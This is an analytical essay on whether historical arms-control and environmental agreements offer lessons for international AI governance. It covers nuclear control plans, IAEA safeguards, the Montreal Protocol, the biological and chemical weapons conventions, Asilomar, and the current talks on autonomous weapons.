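Middle powers increasingly see a need to work together, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But they can want an agreement badly and still be unable to get one, which is why Krasodomski thinks Britain needs the United States and China on board. Their failure to obtain a treaty is therefore weak evidence of neglect. Whether they require testing and incident reports at home is a fairer measure of priority, because the main obstacles there are money, staff and fear of losing investment.

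A US president who thinks the danger is a hoax, wants the economic growth and distrusts international bodies has three separate reasons to refuse cooperation, so removing one would probably not change the policy. For example, better verification would address the worry that China might cheat, but it would not persuade a president who doesn't believe the danger is real. Other American officials can act without him, as the attorneys general have, at least against companies within their jurisdiction.

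## Nuclear governance as a precedent

People who think governments will act on AI only after a disaster cite nuclear weapons, and so do people who hope rivals can agree in time. The record partly supports both. Scientists warned of an arms race before anyone had built a bomb, and the boldest plans for international control failed within 17 months of Hiroshima. The agreements that still matter came one to five decades later.

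### The scientists' warnings

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt that an arms race would follow the war. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and start negotiating. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this period for lessons about AI and note that Bohr did not explain how international control would work.

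Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, made a fuller case in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that other countries might have bombs within ten. Without an immediate agreement, they wrote, the first demonstration would mean "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

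Many officials were worse than the scientists at forecasting when the American nuclear monopoly would end. One American war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium needed to build a bomb. The scientists' better record is a reason to listen when scientists warn about a technology they are building, although it does not show that those warning about AI are right.

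In the best-known appeal, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955, eleven scientists and intellectuals asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could no longer serve their purposes. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 onwards, much as Chinese and Western scientists now meet to discuss AI. According to someone who heard Bertrand Russell speak in the 1940s, he had argued then that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb.

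### The plans of 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of March 1946, proposed that a United Nations authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The consultants who drafted it, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors alone could not stop a country with its own mines and reactors from cheating. The authority would spread the facilities across several countries so that none gained a large advantage if the system collapsed. Countries would receive "denatured" fuel for their power plants, which the consultants believed would be useless for weapons. Making such fuel turned out to be technically impossible, so the plan would have had a serious flaw even if every country had signed it.

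President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch changed the proposal to return uranium mining to private companies and to add swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The report on which the proposal was based had left out enforcement because its drafters did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its own bombs only at the end of the process.

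Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention ended the plan's chances of adoption.

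Historians give several reasons for the failure, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that there were more than enough of them:

- **The order of steps.** The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that this made the Soviets show their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies.
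- **Intrusive inspections.** Checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb.
- **American confidence.** Many officials thought that they could stay ahead for years, so an arms race did not frighten them much.
- **Stalin's decision.** He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.
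- **Domestic politics.** Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch then made so much of the veto in public that he could hardly compromise on it, although it would have meant little in practice. If a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it anyway.

By mid-1946, the American administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet government. In their speeches, both governments appeared to want international control. This account may be lopsided, because historians know much less about Soviet motives than about American ones.

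An AI agreement could face the first two obstacles again. China would have to reveal its data centres to inspectors, and it would want to know what the United States would give up at the same stage.

### What came later, and what prompted it

The next attempt was much less ambitious. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from advanced countries and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. In a history of that agency, the IAEA, included in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the nuclear scholar Trevor Findlay describes secret talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, a draft treaty by a small group of countries, and the agency's opening in Vienna in 1957. It never became the distributor Eisenhower imagined, because both superpowers preferred to supply other countries directly. Inspections, at first a condition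 of such supplies, became its main job.

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Messages between the two countries' leaders took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced one of his offers over the radio. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, without either having to give up any weapons. The hotline had known equipment and operators at both ends, unlike the planned US-China channel for AI incidents.

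In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and both superpowers kept testing underground. The talks had begun in 1958, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis added urgency.

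The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. Talks began in earnest in 1965, a year after China became the fifth country to test a bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls the American and Soviet role a "tacit partnership". Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The five that had tested promised to negotiate disarmament "in good faith", but the treaty set no deadline.

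| Step | Year | Years after Bohr's warning | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, which failed | 1946 | 2 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| IAEA opens | 1957 | 13 | Soviet and British bombs, hydrogen bombs |
| Hotline and partial test ban | 1963 | 19 | Cuban missile crisis, alarm about fallout |
| NPT opens for signature | 1968 | 24 | French and Chinese bombs |
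| First limits on American and Soviet missiles | 1972 | 28 | The Soviet Union caught up in long-range missiles |
| Additional Protocol on inspections | 1997 | 53 | Discovery of Iraq's hidden programme |

The pause letter on AI is less than four years old. In 1948, four years after Bohr's warning, the 1946 plans had failed and nothing had replaced them. The lack of an AI treaty today is therefore weak evidence that governments are unusually negligent. But delay was harmful in the nuclear case, as the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, two years after the IAEA opened. A similar delay would be far more dangerous for AI if the forecasters who expect automated AI research within a year or two are right.

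### How safeguards work

Under the NPT, each country without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the IAEA and declares what nuclear material it has and where. The agency then checks whether the declaration is correct. Roughly 200 inspectors visit sites, take samples and put seals on containers, and the agency uses cameras and satellites to monitor sites between visits.

The accounting works like a stocktake:

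missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts a period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and has 88 kg left. Two kilograms are missing, which could be theft or a measurement error. To judge how much this matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, inspectors aim to detect a loss of that size within about a month.

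Accounting becomes less reliable as a plant gets bigger. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need seals, cameras and a presence at the plant. People monitoring a large AI cluster would have the same difficulty.

A worse weakness of the original system was that inspectors mostly looked at what countries had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, accepted inspections while it worked on a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it report much more of their nuclear activity, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work. Most countries have adopted it, but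 it is voluntary. Findlay's history for Microsoft lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that had not.

The five official nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, but may still sit on the IAEA board that judges the treaty's members. An AI agency on this model would inspect every country except those with the most dangerous systems, nearly the opposite of what people worried about frontier AI want.

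### The record in Iran and Syria

In the early 2000s Iranian whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, describes how the IAEA investigated Iran and reported it to the UN Security Council, and how sanctions led Iran to negotiate. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal two years later, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

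On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. Inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

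IAEA inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in Iran in autumn 2025, but another war halted their work in February 2026. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for a year. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter.

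Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It also worried about leaks, since the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that it lets inspectors in when it suits its interests. Both accounts may be right. In 1946, the Soviet Union also feared that inspections would help an attacker. A register of AI data centres would raise the same fear because an attacker could use it as a list of targets.

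Syria's case took 19 years to settle. Israel bombed an undeclared reactor there in 2007, before inspectors had seen it. Syria refused to explain itself, and in 2011 the IAEA board declared it in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. The case progressed only after President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in 2024. The new government told the agency about nuclear material it had found, and inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods (Al-Monitor, 2026). The board closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

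In both countries, someone other than an inspector first exposed the secret programme, and the agency could establish the facts only with the government's cooperation. The agency cannot punish anyone, but it gave other countries a trusted account of what Iran had and, later, of what nobody could verify any more.

These cases also leave out the countries that never tried to build a bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections are part of the reason, but American and Soviet protection of allies, the cost of a bomb and pressure from both superpowers also discouraged countries from building one. Governments have not funded inspections generously, even though they all recognise the danger. Findlay notes that the agency's budget has not grown in real terms since 1985.

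### Where AI differs

A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both hard to produce. AI chips are also scarce, but anyone who has a finished model can copy it. A significant quantity of uranium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1957, whereas a fixed number of chips can do more every year. The American attempt to corner the world's high-grade uranium after the war is a warning for chip controls. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its poorer ore, but the Soviets tested a bomb within four years.

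Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments owned almost the whole nuclear industry in the 1950s, so an agreement between governments covered the people doing the work. Findlay considers it a flaw that the IAEA kept industry at a distance, and suggests looking at the International Labour Organization, where employers and unions sit beside governments. His chapter appears in a volume published by Microsoft, which would benefit from a formal role in AI governance. Companies could supply expertise without getting a vote. Uranium miners successfully pressed governments to exempt natural uranium from safeguards, which is a reason to be careful about giving industry more influence.

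A nuclear test shakes the ground or leaves radioactive traces. American aircraft picked up such traces within days of the first Soviet test. The partial test ban worked because countries could detect violations from outside, but they have no equivalent way to detect a dangerous ability in an AI model.

A limit on AI would hurt companies, customers and investors, whereas a ban on atomic energy in 1946 would have cost little because hardly anyone earned money from it. Civilian value can also help an agreement by giving countries a reason to join, as access to nuclear technology did under the NPT. Military value is a bigger problem. Further warheads add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful.

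Nuclear negotiators had already seen the destruction of Hiroshima, while a catastrophe caused by AI remains a prediction. Wasil notes that agreement on the danger helped make the IAEA possible. But the Baruch Plan failed a year after Hiroshima despite such agreement, so a visible disaster is not enough to secure international control.

The type of disaster may also affect what governments agree to. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, they took five months to adopt a convention requiring early warning of accidents that could affect other countries. But Findlay finds that neither Chernobyl nor the Fukushima accident of 2011 led to compulsory inspections of reactor safety. Iraq's secret weapons work, by contrast, did lead to more intrusive inspections. After an AI accident, governments might therefore accept a duty to warn each other before they accept inspections of laboratories.

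### Instructive or misleading?

Belfield finds the comparison encouraging because nuclear governance also began with modest steps and took decades to build. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI cites the American and Soviet missile limits as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) contrasts 1946 with 1957 and suggests that partial, targeted measures may be much more feasible than one powerful world authority.

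Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) raise the most serious doubts in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They find a strong precedent for only one kind of international arrangement for powerful military technologies, a non-proliferation treaty combined with rules on use. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a partial exception, but the defences of the time did not work well, so neither side gave up much.

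This is a strong objection to citing the NPT in support of a halt to frontier AI. The NPT let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons and barred others from acquiring them. Its closest AI equivalent is Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors, which China could accept without slowing its own companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues still see room for stronger measures. They want governments to reconsider an international monopoly, the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, because it would need less intrusive monitoring, though countries might have to give up some sovereignty.

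Wasil suggests a more modest standard for success, under which an AI agreement would not have to last forever if it gave researchers enough time to learn how to control advanced systems. By that standard, the Iran deal was partly useful because it limited enrichment for several years before it broke down. The comparison assumes that the time would go into safety research, which no nuclear treaty required.

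### What one case can support

The nuclear record shows that hostile powers can agree to restrain a dangerous technology, but not how likely they are to do so again. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early atomic period as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They suggest, for example, that if Stalin had died in 1945, more accommodating leaders might have come to power.

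It is also hard to tell which conditions mattered. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles, they had seen two cities destroyed, come close to war over Cuba and reached rough parity. The destruction of the two cities had not been enough to produce an agreement in 1946. Some cooperation was possible without a near-disaster, since the IAEA opened five years before the missile crisis. Nor did every agreement require parity, since the hotline and the partial test ban came within ten months of the crisis, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

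An international agreement on AI may have better prospects than one on nuclear weapons had in 1946, because the rivals are more evenly matched. The United States then had a monopoly on the bomb, which made it almost impossible to design a fair exchange. The gap between American and Chinese AI developers is much narrower, and Washington and Beijing also know much more about each other's industries than Washington and Moscow did.

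The Cuban missile crisis is the weakest part of the nuclear precedent for expecting an AI scare to bring governments together. People draw an encouraging lesson from it only because it did not end in nuclear war, though it could have.

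## Precedents from biology, chemistry, the environment and other fields

Governments have also tried to restrict industrial gases, germs, poisons and laboratory experiments. Some of these efforts succeeded without a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima to prompt them, and at least one treaty failed badly although almost every government supported it.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory. The first treaty, in March 1985, committed governments to research but not to cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which bound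 them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to stop using CFCs almost completely.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives three conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success: scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made the deal attractive to developing countries. The first two were not fully in place in 1987. Negotiators left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions because scientists still disagreed about its cause, and the strongest evidence against CFCs came from research flights still under way as the delegates met. Industry had substitutes for only some uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop more within about five years if regulation created a market for them, so the treaty helped produce the alternatives that now seem to explain its success.

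The treaty itself gave countries several reasons to join and stay:

- Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a producer that stayed out would lose customers.
- From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs of switching. China and India joined after the others had agreed to it. Poorer countries also got ten extra years for most cuts.
- A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification.

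The last rule would be valuable in an agreement on AI, because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute. But states accepted it for gases that they expected to stop using anyway. American officials had also calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that nearly 99% of the banned substances have been phased out. The main gap is an exemption for CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators allowed it because they expected only 0.5% to leak and production to fall. Instead, production rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now leaks. Together, these changes make the leak about 19 times (2.63 × 7.2) as large as negotiators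 would have expected from production in 2000. It could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, to around 2073. AI laws that exempt research done before a system's release could develop a similar gap.

Anyone with the right instruments can check the air for banned gases. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. This monitoring is inexpensive but needs continued funding, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

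The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to the weather and says the long-term recovery is on track. Governments can tell a bad year from a failing treaty because they have decades of measurements, but nobody has comparable measurements of the danger from AI.

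A 2016 amendment also extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Biological weapons, with nobody to check

About 5,000 scientists petitioned President Johnson in 1967 to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons the next year, President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, making and keeping such weapons, and it binds almost every country.

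Governments reached agreement within four years, partly because Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to an arsenal that already had nuclear weapons. Negotiators also left out verification. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Some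 Soviet officials had apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In an assurance game, this kind of distrust makes both players race.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to repair the treaty, which would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. These objections had some merit, because vaccine makers and weapons makers use much the same equipment and a small team can remove evidence before a visit. The other countries did not go ahead without the United States, and the convention still has no inspectors.

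Dangerous AI work, like work on biological weapons, is hard to detect, because small computing clusters are hard to find and the same model can serve a hospital or an attacker. The Biological Weapons Convention made germ weapons disreputable, and no government today admits to having them. But a ban on dangerous AI that relied on reputation alone would restrain honest members the most.

### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

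Governments took much longer to ban chemical weapons, although their effects were well known. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and a 1925 treaty prohibited its use but let countries keep stockpiles. Talks on a full ban lasted from 1980 to 1992. During those years Iraq used gas against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and binds all but a few countries.

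The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, which totalled just over 72,000 tonnes, and they also visit ordinary chemical plants. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, which Wasil says can start within 12 hours of notification. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and could invite a demand in return.

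The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies, since private firms handle the dangerous materials for peaceful reasons. American chemical companies supported the convention. They had helped to work out inspection rules that protected trade secrets, and they would have lost exports if the United States had not joined, because members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. A limit on training would cost frontier AI developers far more than inspections cost chemical companies, so developers' support is less likely to last once the details are worked out.

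The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if somebody makes or keeps it to poison people, so the ban covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors also need lists of specific chemicals, and member states added the Novichok nerve agents to those lists only after an attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018. An AI treaty would face the same choice between a definite threshold, such as a number of FLOP, which goes out of date, and a ban on dangerous purposes, which are hard for inspectors to detect.

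Enforcement has been much weaker than inspection. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and went on using chlorine and sarin. Members suspended its privileges in 2021, but Wasil recounts that Russia shielded it from stronger penalties in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had itself used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

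*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, concludes from such cases that an AI agreement will need strong verification, possibly including access to code and data centres. The contrast between the two weapons treaties supports this, but political conditions also differed. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, when Moscow was unusually willing to admit inspectors.

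The OPCW's 41-seat executive council balances regions and reserves some places for countries with large chemical industries. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests a similar arrangement for AI, with permanent seats or extra votes for the leading countries. The United States and China are unlikely to join on worse terms, but smaller countries would have to accept that the countries most likely to be suspected of violations would also help judge compliance.

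### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for more dangerous work. For some experiments they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory.

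The moratorium was voluntary and lasted seven months, and no scientist is known to have broken it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the recommendations a condition of its grants, so a university that ignored them risked losing funding. Private companies could choose whether to follow them. The institutes relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than many had feared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the alarm unjustified.

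The March 2023 pause letter on AI called for a six-month pause, about as long as the biologists waited, but no major company complied. In 1974 the biologists' field was small, its members worked mostly at universities and read one another's results, and hardly anybody was making money from the technique. A researcher who waited lost a publication at worst. For AI, the closest equivalent to the American grant rules would be a condition attached to something companies need, such as government contracts or chips.

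The self-restraint agreed at Asilomar did not cover biological weapons, which the organisers kept off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was beginning to use the new techniques in its weapons programme.

Asilomar solved the problem of when restrictions should end, which treaties usually ignore. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and ozone, and found that none specifies when its goal has been met and the restrictions should end. They mostly say only how a dissatisfied member can leave. There is no need to bring back CFCs or anthrax bombs, but most people who want to limit AI want its benefits eventually. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. Countries could still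 withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, at four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

### Four shorter comparisons

| Case | Who called for it | Time to agreement | Did it bind states? | How others check | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation standards, 1944 | Governments planning for air travel after the war | A conference of about five weeks | Yes, but a state may declare that it departs from a standard | International audits | Largely |
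| CERN, 1953 | Physicists, from 1949 | Four years | Yes, for funding and governance | Members share control and see the accounts | Yes |
| Climate treaties, from 1992 | Scientists, prominently from 1985 | Seven years to the first treaty | Partly, since most emission targets are voluntary | National reports, which experts review | Weakly |
| UN declaration on human cloning, 2005 | France and Germany, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | Four years from their proposal | No | Nobody checks | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |

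The example of aviation suggests that standards work when compliance brings a benefit, such as access to foreign airspace. Microsoft adds that governments were more willing to sign formal treaties at the end of the Second World War than they are now, when looser groups of organisations share most of the work. Microsoft sells AI and may prefer looser arrangements, but the history of climate agreements supports its claim that this shift has happened.

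The climate case shows the limits of what a scientific panel can achieve. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 and helped bring about a climate treaty two years later. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. Governments accepted the science but found the cuts too expensive, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

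CERN tells us little about restraint, because its members wanted more physics and only had to agree on sharing the bill.

The 2023 pause letter listed human cloning among the technologies that society had chosen not to pursue. The UN contributed little to that result. France and Germany wanted a binding ban on producing cloned babies, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, and countries that wanted the research continued it. The lack of a treaty mattered little because nobody had much to gain from a cloned baby and many governments had banned the practice at home.

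### Autonomous weapons, the closest live case

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Governments used the same convention to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had made them standard equipment. This shows that they can agree to a ban without a disaster prompting them when they have little to give up.

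The UN's *Final report* (2017) records that members set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in December 2016. The group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. By then the group had agreed on elements of an instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding. In another UN transcript, Türkiye insists that the group's work should not be a step towards binding rules.

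The convention's review conference in Geneva in November was supposed to settle what came next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the level of support halfway through the week. Brazil, Mexico and five other countries had proposed negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it weakened:

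1. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
3. At about two on Saturday morning the draft called for states to negotiate "an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions, and left its legal force open.
4. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

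Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same result. Members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement". The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked experts only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (UN, 2025). But Guterres had wanted a binding agreement this year.

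Campaigners could now move the talks elsewhere, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. The landmine ban still protected many people, because dozens of other countries had been laying mines. But a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would restrain almost nobody. The choice of forum also matters. In a body that works by consensus, as the Geneva talks do, Russia could block an AI agreement that Washington and Beijing both wanted, even though it has no leading frontier developer.

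### Five features compared

The entries below describe each case around the time of agreement, or now where there is none. CERN is missing because it restrains nobody.

| Case | Visible harm | Cost of restraint | Key actors | Ease of checking | Agreement among experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Antarctic hole, few known victims | Low to moderate | A few large producers | High | Strong on the theory, less on the hole | Held |
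| Biological weapons | Little | Low for Washington, high in Moscow's view | A few state programmes | Very low | Broad | One huge violation |
| Chemical weapons | Severe | Low for most armies | Two very large stockpiles, many factories | Fairly high | Broad | Mostly held |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Low | A small research field | Low, but colleagues talked | Divided | Held |
| Climate | Slight in 1992 | High | Many countries and industries | Fairly high | Strong | Weak |
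| Aviation | Crashes | Low, with access to routes in return | Many | High | Broad | Largely held |
| Human cloning | None | Low for births, higher for research | A few laboratories | Low | Broad on births, divided on research | No treaty, no known births |
| Autonomous weapons | Some reported battlefield use | High for military powers | A few military powers | Low | Divided on new law | No binding rules |
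| **Frontier AI** | Limited so far | Low for incident reports, very high for a halt | Two countries, a few companies | Fair for large clusters, poor for abilities | Divided | No binding limits |

How much the parties had to give up best explains the results. Restraint usually held when it required little sacrifice, even without victims or inspectors, while governments avoided or violated limits that required a lot. For AI, the sacrifice depends on what governments are asked to do. Reporting incidents and agreeing on tests would require little, much like aviation standards, but a halt to frontier training would require countries and investors to give up what they regard as the most valuable technology of the century.

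Visible harm matters less in prompting action than advocates of waiting for a crisis suppose. Biologists stopped their experiments before anyone fell ill, and decades of gas casualties did not lead to a full ban on chemical weapons. The limited damage from the AI incidents of 2026 is therefore a weak reason to predict that no action will follow.

AI looks unusually favourable to an agreement in terms of *key actors*, because the United States and China could settle most of the issues between themselves. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that AI moves faster than climate change and involves more diverse actors, so a deal between so few countries may not be possible for long.

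AI falls between the chemical and biological cases in *ease of checking*. Inspectors could monitor the largest data centres somewhat as they monitor chemical plants, but a model's dangerous abilities are about as hard to determine from outside as the purpose of a vaccine laboratory.

*Agreement among experts* is weaker for AI than it was for climate in the 1990s, and climate negotiators achieved little even with that stronger agreement. At Asilomar, the experts disagreed about the danger but agreed on temporary precautions. AI researchers who disagree about the risk of extinction could similarly support the same tests.

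### Weaknesses of the method

People who look for precedents find treaties more easily than failed attempts. For example, a list that starts with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention makes chemical disarmament look easier than it was. In 1899, governments at The Hague had already banned shells designed to spread poison gas, but gas still became a common weapon in the First World War. Treaties are also most likely to exist where the problem was easy, so their good record is weak evidence of how well they would work on a hard one.

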